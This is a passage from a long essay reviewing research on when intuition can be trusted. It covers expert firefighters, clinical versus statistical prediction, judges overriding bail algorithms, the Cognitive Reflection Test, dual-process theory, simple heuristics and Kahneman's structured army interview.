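In one incident, an officer led his men into a burning house and sprayed water on what seemed to be the center of the fire, at the back. The water had less effect than he expected, and he noticed that the house was getting very hot and was very quiet. He had no idea what was going on, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The fire had been in the basement. The officer credited a "sixth sense", but Klein and colleagues thought he had noticed that the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together as they do in an ordinary house fire.

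Klein called his account the recognition-primed decision model. It has three steps:

1. The commander recognizes the kind of situation, and a usual response comes to mind.
2. He imagines carrying out that response in this particular place to see whether it would work.
3. If it would, he does it. If he sees a flaw, he adjusts the plan, and if he can't easily fix it he moves on to the next most plausible response and imagines that.

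He takes the first plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The second step is deliberate, so the model describes someone who relies on a hunch and also checks it. The check is quick, since most of these decisions took less than a minute.

One of the incidents was a fire at an oil pumping station that took almost a week to contain. The local firefighters had never dealt with anything like it, and they eventually called in consultants. People made 10 of the 22 decisions there by recognition, compared with 117 of 134 in the other incidents. When they lacked relevant experience, they debated the options, often as a group.

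The study has weaknesses as evidence that intuition works. The officers were recalling events, some more than five years old, and the researchers had to infer much of their thinking. Klein and colleagues also say they studied how commanders decide, not whether they decide correctly. They noticed that the commanders made some errors of judgment.

Research on nurses in newborn intensive care units comes closer to testing accuracy. Kahneman and Klein report that experienced nurses could detect dangerous infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first couldn't say how. The researchers Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter went through particular cases with them and identified the signs the nurses had been using. Some weren't yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Crandall then helped create a program to teach the signs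 to new nurses. Kahneman and Klein don't give the number of false alarms, which a hospital would also want to know.

### Two conditions for trusting a hunch

Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong. In the 1950s, as a young psychologist in the Israeli army, he assessed candidates for officer training. He felt that he had come to know each one and could predict their performance in combat. Statistics from the officer school showed that the assessments were almost worthless, but his feeling of insight was just as strong with the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

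He and Klein worked together for several years to find out where their views conflicted, and to their surprise they mostly agreed. They concluded that people develop skilled intuition only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough. Some cues reliably go with some outcomes, even if nobody can name those cues.
2. The person has had enough practice to learn them, with feedback that is quick and clear.

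A regular environment can still be uncertain. Poker players lose many hands they play well, but good play wins more often over time, so they can learn it.

Practice doesn't help if the environment isn't regular. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' long-term forecasts of political and economic events for about fifteen years, and the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein mention an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed that certain patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions usually came true.

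*Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, describes experiments in which people read about defendants and predicted who would commit another crime. In some of these, people did as well as a statistical formula, but they found out immediately whether each guess was right. Studies without immediate feedback reported much lower accuracy. Because these were different studies with different participants, feedback may not fully explain the difference. Real judges don't get immediate feedback, and they work from messier information.

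Kahneman and Klein also agreed that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is right. People tend to feel sure when the information they have fits together, even if it is poor. An interviewer who hears from a candidate's friend, cousin and old roommate that he is hard-working has three consistent reports but very little evidence. A hunch that comes from skill feels no different from one that doesn't. The fire officer and the young Kahneman assessing officer candidates were both convinced, but only the fire officer's intuition was well founded. Kahneman and Klein therefore recommend asking what kind of environment a judgment comes from and how the person learned it, and paying much less attention to how certain the person feels.

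Their first condition is hard to apply without circular reasoning. They have independent evidence that share prices are unpredictable, but they infer that politics is unpredictable mainly from the experts' failure. If the only evidence that an environment is irregular is that experts fail in it, then saying they fail because the environment is irregular explains nothing. A better test is whether any method, including a formula, can predict the outcomes.

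### Four professions

A chess master easily meets both conditions. The rules stay the same from game to game, and a player learns within hours whether a plan worked and can study thousands of earlier games.

Weather forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, and they are good at routine forecasts of temperature and rain. They are less good at forecasting hail, which is rarer and so gives them less practice. Kahneman and Klein think it is normal for professionals to be expert at only some parts of their job. The psychologist James Shanteau listed occupations in which experienced people performed well and occupations in which they performed badly, and nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Weather forecasters seem to know their limits, and typically refuse to make judgments outside their field.

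Stock picking does not meet the first condition. If public information reliably showed that a share was about to rise, buyers would already have pushed up the price. Prices change all day, so stock pickers get plenty of feedback, but they can learn almost nothing from it. Some will still look skilled by luck. If 1,000 people each have a 50% chance of beating the market each year, about 31 will beat it five years in a row, and they will probably be the most confident. Some stock pickers may have real expertise of another kind, such as judging whether a company's products will sell, and mistake it for the ability to judge whether its shares are cheap.

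Job interviewers have only weak regularities to learn, and their feedback is poor. They find out months later how the people they hired turned out, and never how the people they rejected would have done. A manager who was impressed at the interview may give the new employee better projects and more help, which makes the first impression come true, much as with the physician and the typhoid patients. Shanteau includes "personnel selectors" in his list of experts who perform poorly, along with stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges.

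*Predictive accuracy of surgeon gestalt for adverse postoperative outcomes*, a 2025 review, covered 34 studies and 33,657 patients. Surgeons relying on their overall impression were good at telling which patients were more likely to die, but they consistently overestimated the risk of death. One suggested reason is that surgeons remember patients who died more readily than those who recovered uneventfully. Another is that they were thinking of deaths after the studies' 30-day limit. A hospital could reasonably trust a surgeon's judgment that one patient is in more danger than another, but look up the percentage risk.

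### Experts against formulas

The strongest case for setting intuition aside comes from the American psychologist Paul Meehl. In a short 1954 book, he collected about 20 studies that compared human forecasts, mostly by clinical psychologists, with those of simple statistical formulas. The forecasts covered outcomes such as success at school and violent behavior. The formulas used only part of the information the psychologists had, but were more accurate in almost every study. Kahneman read the book in 1955 and found that it made sense of his experience in the army.

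In 2000, William Grove and colleagues combined 136 such studies, most of them in psychology and medicine. The formula was clearly more accurate in 63 studies (46%), the two methods did about equally well in 65 (48%), and the experts were more accurate in 8 (6%). Formulas had some of their largest leads in predicting college grades, throat infections, job turnover and suicide attempts.

When a formula and experts are equally accurate, a clinic has reason to choose the formula, which is usually cheaper and faster. But the experts were as accurate as the formula in about half of the studies, which would be unlikely if their judgment were worthless.

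Kahneman and Klein warn against concluding that the experts were incompetent. In most of these tasks, the outcomes were hard to predict by any method, and the formulas were often wrong too. None of the studies found experts missing a strong, obvious cue that the formula used, because people are good at learning strong cues. Formulas do better than experts where the cues are weak, but they don't help much where there are hardly any cues. *Suicide risk assessment*, a 2026 article, describes an analysis of 365 studies in which no single risk factor predicted suicide much better than chance, and prediction hadn't improved in fifty years. The article adds that therapists wouldn't judge by a single factor anyway.

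### Why simple formulas win

Unlike people, a formula gives the same answer every time it gets the same information. In a 1970 study that showed how much this matters, Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality test scores whether each of 861 patients, whose diagnoses were known independently, was psychotic or neurotic. He then worked out how much weight each clinician seemed to give each of the 11 scores and used those weights to make a formula that imitated that clinician. On new cases, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, although each was built only from its clinician's judgments, not the correct diagnoses.

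This sounds impossible, but some simple mathematics explains it. Suppose that a clinician's rating of a patient, J, is the sum of two parts. One part, M, is what her usual way of weighing the scores would give. The other, e, is whatever varies from one occasion to the next, perhaps because she is tired or has just seen a very disturbed patient. If e has nothing to do with M or with the patient's real condition, then

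corr(J, condition) = corr(M, condition) × SD(M) / SD(J)

where "corr" means correlation and "SD" is the standard deviation, a measure of how much something varies. J varies more than M because it also contains e, so the fraction is less than 1, and her ratings are less accurate than her own method. If e varies as much as M does, the fraction is 1/√2, or about 0.71, and a correlation of 0.40 falls to 0.28. Goldberg's formulas estimated M and left out e.

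The calculation depends on e being pure noise. Goldberg's clinicians saw only test scores, so they had little chance to notice anything that his formulas left out. If a clinician meets the patient, e may also reflect useful information, such as a strange remark, and a formula that drops e loses that information along with the noise.

Inconsistency is the main reason people lose to formulas, but there are others. Meehl blamed neglect of the base rate, which is how common something is before one looks at the particular case. If 2% of borrowers default, an applicant who seems a little shifty is still very likely to pay, but a loan officer may easily forget this during the conversation. Formulas have largely replaced loan officers' judgment, and Kahneman and Klein think the decisions are now fairer, faster and cheaper. People also lose to machines at very predictable tasks because their attention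 occasionally lapses, which is why some airports have driverless trains.

In *Clinicians’ practices and attitudes toward depression assessment*, a 2026 survey, 80% of clinicians weighed the information by experience and judgment to reach their final assessment, while about one in ten said they used a statistical method. Grove and Meehl wrote that using the less accurate of two methods "is not only unscientific and irrational, it is unethical". The survey suggests that clinicians rely on judgment mainly because they have few tested, easy-to-use formulas, not out of stubbornness. Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs many similar past cases, a measurable outcome, and conditions that won't soon change, requirements that no one could have met for the pumping station fire.

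Some critics object in principle to applying figures from a group to one person, a problem raised in *Challenges to court room mental health decision-making in the face of uncertainty*, a 2026 paper on expert evidence. If 30% of people with a man's score become violent, no one can tell from the score whether he is one of them. A psychiatrist's intuition has the same limit, because it comes from experience of other patients. The objection is stronger when the expert knows something about this man that sets him apart from the group.

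### Letting experts overrule the formula

Meehl gave the standard example of knowledge that a formula lacks. A formula might predict from a man's habits that he will go to the movies tonight, but anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) argues that judges may likewise need to override a formula because the data contain an error or the case has unusual features. Experts also help build formulas by identifying which cues to include. A formula for detecting infections in newborns would have lacked several useful signs if researchers had not questioned the nurses.

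Experts who can overrule a formula usually make its predictions worse. *A scoping review and meta-analyses of clinical override use in structured risk* (2025) covers 21 studies of tools that estimate whether an offender will commit another crime and that let staff change the result. Accuracy here is the chance that a person who reoffended had a higher rating than a person who didn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. In studies that looked separately at the offenders whose ratings staff had changed, accuracy fell from 0.674 before the change to 0.593 after it, which removed nearly half of the tool's improvement over chance. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, on a tool used in Ontario, also found that adjusted ratings predicted worse than unadjusted ones.

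Part of this loss may not be real. If staff raise someone's rating and this leads to closer supervision, the supervision may stop him from reoffending and make their decision look like a mistake.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied a similar question with a more careful design. Bail judges in a large American city receive a computer recommendation on whether to release each defendant before trial, and they often overrule it. Cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate how many defendants would have missed court or been arrested again if the judges had followed the algorithm while releasing the same proportion of people. The judges' decisions raised the rate of such misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%, compared with following the algorithm. Ninety percent of the judges did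 worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70% did no better than random overrides would have.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as much experience as the others and overruled it about as often, in similar cases. They seem to have done better because of how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges reported giving more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the weaker judges to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on bail. Most judges' departures from the formula were noise, as with Goldberg's clinicians, but a few judges knew something useful that the formula left out.

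Experience didn't separate the two groups, which fits Kahneman and Klein's second condition. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court, so the judge may learn little more in twenty years than in five. *Diagnosing intuition*, a 2025 paper on clinical practice, reports that some doctors think younger colleagues should trust their gut feelings less than older ones do. That is sensible where doctors find out what happened to their patients, but length of service alone doesn't make intuition reliable.

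The evidence is also mixed in other professions. Angelova and colleagues cite research in which managers who often overruled a hiring recommendation ended up with worse employees. By contrast, *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a study in which child-welfare workers were more likely to reject a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to do so.

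These results support letting experts overrule a formula for specific reasons, such as a wrong entry in the file or a fact the formula doesn't include, and then checking how their exceptions turn out. Such reasons are rare, so an expert who rejects a third of the recommendations is probably rejecting many good ones. But an expert who never rejects any may have stopped examining them, since people who supervise an automatic system tend to become less watchful. Checking the results is also the only reliable way to find the one judge in ten whose exceptions improve on the formula, because the other nine may feel just as sure.

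## How fast answers and slow reasoning work together

In the standard dual-process account, intuition (System 1) first proposes an answer, and deliberation (System 2) usually accepts it but sometimes overrides it. Theorists call this the default-interventionist model because people keep the intuitive answer by default and deliberate only when something prompts them to intervene. Scientific American compares System 1 to Kirk and System 2 to Spock from Star Trek.

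If the model is right, the advice to suppress intuition makes sense at least for problems where nearly everyone's first thought is wrong.

### The price of the ball

The standard example is a sum. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so what does the ball cost? Most people immediately think of 10 cents. But if the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair would cost $1.20. Calling the price of the ball *x* gives the right answer:

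x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10

2x = 0.10

x = 0.05

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat costs $1.05.

Frederick (2005), in *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, combined this problem with two others to make a three-question test. In one, 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, and the question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100. People tend to say 100 minutes, but each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes, so the answer is 5. In the other, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, and the question is when it covered half the lake. People tend to say day 24, but the answer is day 47.

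Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly American college students. A third of them got every question wrong, and only 17% got all three right. At MIT, 48% had a perfect score, compared with 5% at the University of Toledo, but even at MIT 7% got nothing right.

Several details suggest that people who gave the right answer had first thought of the wrong one. Some had written 10 cents in the margin, crossed it out and put 5 cents, and nobody had done the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of others would solve the problem, whereas people who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer. People also did much better on problems where no answer came to mind immediately. For example, if a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, people have to work out that the bagel costs 12 cents.

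Frederick also found that high scorers were more patient in some choices about money. Offered an imaginary $3,400 this month or $3,800 next month, 60% of those with perfect scores chose to wait, compared with 35% of those who scored zero. Waiting is clearly sensible, because few investments pay close to 12% in a month. But the two groups hardly differed on whether to have a 30-minute massage in two weeks or a 45-minute one later, a choice people can't settle with arithmetic.

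The Cognitive Reflection Test measures arithmetic skill as well as the habit of checking, since someone who is bad at arithmetic can check an answer and still miss the mistake. *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* cites an analysis of 118 studies in which 32% of people solved the bat-and-ball problem, 40% solved the one about machines and 48% solved the one about lily pads.

### People who reflect and keep the wrong answer

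Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The formation and revision of intuitions*, reported 59 new studies of the bat-and-ball problem with 72,310 participants. Getting people to reflect helped less than the override model would suggest. According to Byrd, in *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later*, nearly half of the online participants answered 10 cents even after the researchers told them it was wrong. Another version multiplied the prices by a hundred, stated that the answer was $5, and asked people to type 5 in the box. *A Bat and Ball made me Sad* reports that 23% still got it wrong, though some of them were probably not reading.

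In CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, Meyer describes an experiment in which researchers told some participants that a bat cost $100 and a ball cost $10, then asked whether the prices differed by $100. Hardly anyone said yes. Other participants had arrived at the same prices by getting the bat-and-ball problem wrong, and three-quarters of them insisted that the prices did differ by $100. Carelessness can't explain this result. These participants could do the subtraction, but their answer to the problem had apparently affected how they did it.

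Meyer expects people to make the same mistake with loans. Someone who borrows $100 and repays $10 a month for a year pays $120 in all, which looks like 20% interest. But the true annual rate is 41.3%, because the borrower starts repaying after a month and so owes much less than $100 for most of the year. Meyer predicts that many people will stick to 20% even after someone explains this.

Overriding an intuition takes more than pausing. A person has to notice that something is wrong, find a better answer, and be willing to give up the old one. In Meyer's experiments, far fewer people solved the problem under time pressure, but encouraging people to take longer made little difference.

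### Answering the same question twice

The psychologist Wim De Neys doubts that people who reason well usually do it by correcting themselves. He and his colleagues have tested this with a method that Valerie Thompson and others introduced in 2011, in which people answer every problem twice. They must first give the answer that comes to mind first, and can then take as long as they like over the second.

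The researchers try to make deliberation impossible during the first answer. *Adieu Bias* describes a typical version, in which participants briefly see a three-by-three grid with four dots in it and have to remember the pattern. They then have three seconds to answer a short question about probability, and afterwards they have to pick out the pattern from four grids. Remembering the dots takes up working memory, which deliberation needs. Participants then see the question again, with no dots and no time limit.

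People who reach the right answer after deliberating either corrected a wrong first answer, as the override model says, or were right from the start. Bago and De Neys (2017), in *Fast logic?*, found that people frequently gave the correct answer first, even on problems designed to suggest a wrong one. Bago and De Neys (2019), in *The Smart System 1*, ran seven more studies on the bat-and-ball problem. Many of the people who solved it after thinking had already solved it under time pressure while memorizing a pattern of dots. Bago and De Neys concluded that these people deliberated to check a correct answer rather than to correct a wrong one.

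In 2026, Jérémie Beucler and De Neys extended the method to puzzles where people look for a word that goes with three others. For *river*, *note* and *account*, the answer is *bank*. Hendrick reports in *Rethinking Fast and Slow* that when people's final answer was correct, their first answer had also been correct about 70% of the time, though they had only six to eight seconds to give that first answer. People whose knowledge of words was more closely connected did better on the first answer. Harder puzzles, where the words were less closely related, needed more deliberation.

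People who do well on these tests also seem to have better first thoughts. In *The smart intuitor*, Raoelison, Thompson and De Neys (2020) found that cognitive capacity, roughly general mental ability, had a correlation of 0.44 with getting the answer right at once and 0.22 with correcting a wrong first answer. Based on the squared correlations, capacity accounts for about 19% of the variation in the first and 5% in the second.

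Thompson, Pennycook and colleagues (2018), in *Do Smart People Have Better Intuitions?*, had found something similar. In one experiment, participants read that a group contained far more people of one kind than another, then read a description of one member that fitted a stereotype of the rarer kind. When told to judge by the description alone, people with high capacity found it hard to ignore the numbers. People with low capacity instead found it hard to ignore the stereotype when told to judge by the numbers. For the high-capacity group, the statistics seem to have been the more intuitive information.

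These studies don't show where good intuitions come from, but practice is an obvious candidate. In *Thinking fast, slow, and super slow*, the mathematician David Bessis describes how a friend gave him the bat-and-ball problem, expecting him to say 10 cents, and he correctly answered 5 without calculating anything. Bessis thinks people should train their intuition instead of trying to ignore it. Experiments by Esther Boissin, De Neys and others found that after a short explanation of such a problem, many people who used to get it wrong could solve new versions on their first, hurried answer.

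### Objections to the experiments

Meyer thinks that De Neys and his colleagues overstate how many people solve the bat-and-ball problem by intuition. Their participants answered several versions of the problem, and many of the fast correct answers came on later trials, when people could have already worked out the trick. Those answers may reflect a method learned minutes earlier rather than a correct intuition about a new problem. In *Slower is not always better*, correct answers took longer than the intuitive wrong one, which also supports the override model on this problem.

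A correct fast answer may also come from a crude shortcut. Handley, Ghasemi and Bialek (2023) argue in *Illusory intuitions* that people can seem to have an intuitive sense of logic when they are responding to a superficial feature of the problem that happens to go with the right answer. Similarly, a student who picks the longest option on a multiple-choice chemistry test will sometimes be right without having an intuition for chemistry.

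The type of problem also matters. Charbit, Boissin and De Neys (2024) used the two-answer method with 100 people on intelligence-test items that involve working out which shape completes a pattern. They found that 38% needed deliberation to be right, 12% were right by intuition, and 50% were wrong. About three-quarters of those who succeeded did so by deliberating, nearly the reverse of the result for word puzzles. This makes sense, because finding *bank* means recalling something familiar, while a new pattern of shapes has to be worked out.

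Researchers also can't be sure that people under time pressure aren't deliberating a little. De Neys (2023), in *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking*, admits this and says that no agreed number of seconds separates intuition from deliberation. He answers that tightening the time limit and adding to the memory load usually doesn't change the results. He also cites a large study in which Lawson, Larrick and Soll made deliberation difficult on a wide range of reasoning problems, and accuracy fell from 62% to 52%. Deliberation therefore helped, but people could do without it on most of the questions they were able to answer.

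Byrd asked people to think aloud while solving problems and found that about 20% to 80% of correct answers came without reflection, depending on the problem. The bat-and-ball problem was at the high end. He says both sides agree that some people solve that problem correctly without reflecting, but disagree about how many do and how they do it.

### Whether there are two systems

De Neys also found a gap in the override model. If people deliberate only when their intuition is wrong, they first need some way to detect the error. The usual explanation is that System 2 detects a conflict between the intuitive answer and the correct one. But if only System 2 can work out the correct answer, it must already have done so before it can detect the conflict.

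He proposes that intuition often produces more than one answer, with different strengths. When one answer is much stronger, a person feels sure and goes with it. When two are about equally strong, the person feels uncertain and deliberates until the uncertainty is gone. Some evidence supports this. Suppose one tray holds 10 marbles, 1 of them red, another holds 100 marbles, 9 of them red, and drawing a red one wins a prize. The small tray gives a 10% chance and the large one 9%, but many people choose the large tray because it has more red marbles. They tend to be slower and less confident about this choice than when the large tray has 11 red marbles and really is better. So even when they choose wrongly, they seem to sense that the problem is not straightforward.

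The proposal also explains why people so often fail to check their answers. Someone who thinks of 10 cents and feels only slight doubt has little to prompt them to stop and check. Confidence is also a poor guide to accuracy, as Kahneman and Klein found with experts, so people who check only when they feel unsure will miss the mistakes that seem most convincing to them.

Dewey, in *Categorizing Judgments as Likely to be Selected by Intuition or Deliberation*, points out that thinking of an answer is different from choosing it. In the bat-and-ball problem, intuition may produce both 5 cents and 10 cents, but people may usually need deliberation to settle on 5. If so, much of the override model still holds.

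Other psychologists doubt that the mind divides into two systems. David Melnikoff and John Bargh argued in 2018 that being fast, unconscious, effortless and unintended are four separate properties, and that a mental process can easily have some without the others. Skilled typing, for instance, is fast and takes little effort, but people do it on purpose. The bat-and-ball problem also fits the division badly. Byrd reports that people usually get 10 cents by subtracting $1.00 from $1.10, and often know that they did so. If they can describe the step, the answer isn't strictly an intuition. In *Slower is not always better*, 259 wrong answers to this problem were 10 cents and only 15 were anything else. People going by a vague feeling would have given more varied answers, so most of the people who answered 10 cents probably did an easy but incorrect calculation. *Enriching Psychological Research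 by Exploring the Source and Nature of Noise* (2025) likewise calls the usual explanation, that analysis failed to check an intuition, an oversimplification.

People check some of their first thoughts and not others, whether or not two mental systems are responsible. The practical question is how much checking is worth doing.

### Why thinking less can be rational

Thinking takes time and attention that a person could spend on something else. Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths, who reviewed this idea in 2020 under the name resource-rational analysis, judge a way of thinking by how good its results are after subtracting what it costs:

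Value(method) = E[utility of the resulting choice] − E[cost of thinking]

Here E means the average one should expect. The formula closely resembles the one for the value of information, except that the person's own thoughts replace outside facts.

The best amount of thinking depends on the stakes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a person must choose between two options, one of which pays a prize and the other nothing. Each consideration they think of has a 70% chance of pointing to the right option, independently of the others, and takes 50 cents' worth of time. They choose the option that most of the considerations favor.

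| Considerations | Chance of choosing correctly | Net value if the prize is $10 | Net value if the prize is $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | $6.50 | $69.50 |
| 3 | 78% | $6.34 | $76.90 |
| 15 | 95% | $2.00 | $87.50 |

For the $10 prize, the person should go with the first thing that comes to mind, even though it will be wrong three times in ten. For the $100 prize, they should stop after 15 considerations, because each further pair adds less to their expected winnings than it costs. Someone who weighs 15 considerations for every $10 decision will be right more often but worse off overall.

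Lieder and Griffiths use this approach to explain some familiar biases. For example, when people estimate a quantity by adjusting from a number they have in mind, they tend to stop too close to that number. Each adjustment removes less error than the one before, so at some point it is sensible to stop while the estimate is still slightly off. In experiments, people stopped earlier when the penalty for taking time was higher and adjusted further when the penalty for errors was higher, as the theory predicts.

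The theory can be used to excuse too many mistakes, because anyone can suppose that avoiding a mistake would have taken too much effort. Lieder and Griffiths try to prevent this by specifying in advance what a person's mind can do and how much effort each step takes, and then testing whether people behave accordingly. Deciding how much to think also takes thought, but they argue that people mostly learn from experience which methods work well in which situations, instead of working out how much to think.

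Saving effort only partly explains how people answer the bat-and-ball problem. A student paid a fixed fee to fill in a questionnaire gains nothing by getting it right, so not checking may be reasonable. But the participants who argued that $100 and $10 differ by $100 were using effort to defend their mistake.

### Simple rules

Lieder and Griffiths assume that people usually trade some accuracy for less effort. Gigerenzer argues that a simple rule can be more accurate as well as easier.

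Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein asked students in Chicago and in Germany which city had more people, San Diego or San Antonio. About 62% of the Americans got it right, and all of the Germans did. Many of the Germans had never heard of San Antonio, so they could pick the city they had heard of, a rule Gigerenzer calls the recognition heuristic. The Americans couldn't use it because they had heard of both. The rule works because people tend to hear about large cities more often, but their impressions can go out of date. San Antonio had overtaken San Diego by the 2010 census, so a German student using the same rule now would probably get the answer wrong.

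Another of his rules, take-the-best, is for people who recognize both cities and know something about them. To guess which of two German cities is larger:

1. Start with the most reliable clue, such as whether a city is the national capital.
2. If one city has it and the other doesn't, choose the city that has it and stop.
3. Otherwise go on to the next most reliable clue, such as whether the city hosts trade fairs or has a team in the top soccer league.

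The rule, called take-the-best, ignores every clue after the first one that separates the cities. In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it with multiple regression, a statistical method that weighs all the clues, using 20 real data sets on topics such as house prices and school dropout rates. On the cases used to fit both methods, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. On new cases, regression fell to 68% and take-the-best to 71%. Take-the-best used 2.4 clues on average, and regression used 7.7.

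A method can go wrong in two ways. It can be too simple to capture the real pattern, which statisticians call bias, or it can be so flexible that it picks up accidents in the data it learned from, which they call variance. For predictions of a quantity, the average squared error is

error = bias² + variance + noise

where the noise is whatever no method could predict. A simple rule often has more bias than a complex one, but it may have so much less variance that its total error is smaller. This matters most when data are scarce. In 2009, Victor DeMiguel and colleagues compared 14 sophisticated ways of choosing investments with the rule of dividing one's money equally among them, and none was consistently better than the simple rule. They calculated that a standard optimizing method would need about 3,000 months of data, or 250 years, to beat an equal split among 25 assets.

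In some situations, the simple rule of stopping at the first clue that separates the cities always gives the same choice as adding up all the clues. Suppose the correct weights for four clues are 8, 4, 2 and 1. If the first clue favors one city, the other three can't reverse that because they add up to only 7. The second clue likewise outweighs the two after it, 4 to 3. If the weights were 8, 6, 5 and 4, the two methods could easily give different choices.

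Gigerenzer takes these results as evidence against the usual standards of rationality, which he thinks wrongly assume that more information and calculation are always better. His critics reply that a better comparison method removes much of the simple rules' advantage. Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed in 2018 that take-the-best behaves like a statistical method with extremely strong prior assumptions. When they softened those assumptions, so that later clues got a little weight instead of none, the method did better than both take-the-best and ordinary regression. On this view, the simple rules do well because they avoid mistaking noise in the data for a pattern, but ignoring information is rarely the best way to avoid that mistake.

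The critics seem right that the rules' success can't count against epistemic rationality, since Gigerenzer judges the rules by its standard, how often they are correct. But he is right that telling people to weigh everything is poor advice, especially when they have little data and no computer. A person choosing between two apartments can't run the softened version in their head, and may do better with one good reason than with twelve badly weighted ones.

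### Leaving a hard choice to the unconscious

In 2006, the Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and three colleagues argued in the journal *Science* that conscious thought is best for simple choices and that people should leave complex ones to unconscious thought. They reasoned that conscious thought is precise but can handle only a few things at once, and they believed unconscious thought can handle many more.

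In their best-known experiment, participants read about four imaginary cars, one of which had clearly more good features than the others. Some participants read 4 facts about each car and others read 12. Half of them then thought about the cars for four minutes, while the rest solved anagrams to keep them from consciously thinking about the cars. With 4 facts, those who had thought consciously did somewhat better. With 12 facts, about 60% of those who had done anagrams chose the best car, compared with about a quarter of the conscious thinkers, which is no better than guessing. The researchers also found that shoppers who had thought a lot before buying furniture were less pleased with it a few weeks later than those who had thought little.

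The advice to read the facts, do something else and then go with one's gut became popular, and Galef echoes it in her 2011 talk. Other researchers soon had trouble getting the same result. One alternative explanation was that people form an impression of the cars while reading about them. Those who then solve anagrams report that impression, while those who must think for four minutes try to reconstruct it from the few facts they still remember. In that case, the anagrams didn't help, and the four minutes of forced thinking without notes did some harm.

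Mark Nieuwenstein and colleagues published the most thorough test in 2015. They repeated the experiment with 399 people, under the conditions supporters considered most favorable, and found no advantage for distraction. They also combined the earlier studies and found that the advantage appeared mainly in the small ones. Small studies can easily produce large differences by chance. If everyone in two groups of 20 has a 50% chance of choosing the best car, the groups will still differ by 30 percentage points or more about one time in twelve. With 200 people in each group, this would practically never happen. Nieuwenstein and colleagues concluded that there is no reliable support for the idea that people make better decisions after being distracted than after deliberating.

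Car buyers don't have to rely on memory as the experiment's participants did, so a person weighing a dozen relevant features should write them down.

Deliberation can make a judgment worse if it leads people to give weight to the wrong things. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler asked students to taste five strawberry jams that experts had already ranked. The ratings of students who just tasted the jams agreed fairly well with the experts' (a correlation of 0.55). Students who first had to write down why they liked or disliked each jam agreed with the experts much less (0.11). They seem to have focused on reasons that were easy to put into words, such as texture, and then changed their ratings to fit. In a similar study, basketball fans who analyzed their reasons predicted results less accurately than fans who didn't. *When intuitions are useful* suggests that careful thought leads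 fans to give too much weight to injured players and recent form.

### Kahneman's interview

In 1955 the Israeli army asked Kahneman, then a 21-year-old lieutenant, to design a better interview for recruits to combat units. He tells the story in *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The interviewers had been chatting with each recruit for 15 or 20 minutes and then judging how well he would do as a soldier, and these judgments had turned out to be almost useless. Meehl's book had convinced Kahneman that the interviewers should collect facts and leave the overall verdict to a calculation. His procedure had three steps:

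1. List six traits that matter in a soldier, such as responsibility and sociability, and write factual questions about each. For example, an interviewer might ask how many jobs the recruit had held and how punctual he had been.
2. Ask about one trait at a time and score it from 1 to 5 before going on to the next. This keeps a good impression of one trait from raising the scores for the others.
3. Add up the six scores.

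The interviewers hated it, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. He compromised by adding a last step. After scoring a recruit, they were to close their eyes, imagine him as a soldier, and give him one more score from 1 to 5.

A few months later, Kahneman compared the scores of several hundred recruits with their commanders' reports. The sum of the six traits predicted performance much better than the old interviews had. Kahneman describes the improvement as going from "completely useless" to "moderately useful". To his surprise, the closed-eyes score predicted performance just as well as the sum, so he gave the two equal weight in the final result. When he visited a base some 45 years later, the army was still telling its interviewers to close their eyes.

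The intuitive score came from the same interviewers whose impressions had been worthless under the old system. This time, before they closed their eyes to form an impression, they had gathered relevant facts and judged them separately, so they were less likely to be swayed by a firm handshake. Kahneman concluded that intuition adds something even in a job interview, but only after this kind of disciplined preparation.

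His account covers one army's recruits and relies on memories more than fifty years old, but later research supports the first two steps of the procedure. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalyzed decades of hiring studies and estimated that interviews with fixed questions and scoring correlate at 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for informal interviews. The evidence for the closed-eyes score is weaker. In 2013, Nathan Kuncel and colleagues combined studies in which experts and formulas had used the same information about applicants. The formulas' predictions correlated at 0.44 with job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' overall judgments.

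The army's procedure limited the damage a bad hunch could do, because the closed-eyes score counted for half of the total and the interviewer couldn't use it to veto the rest. Later in the book, Kahneman gives ordinary employers stricter advice, telling them to score the traits, add up the scores and hire the person with the highest total, even if they like someone else better.

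## What happens when people suppress a feeling, rethink it or use it as evidence

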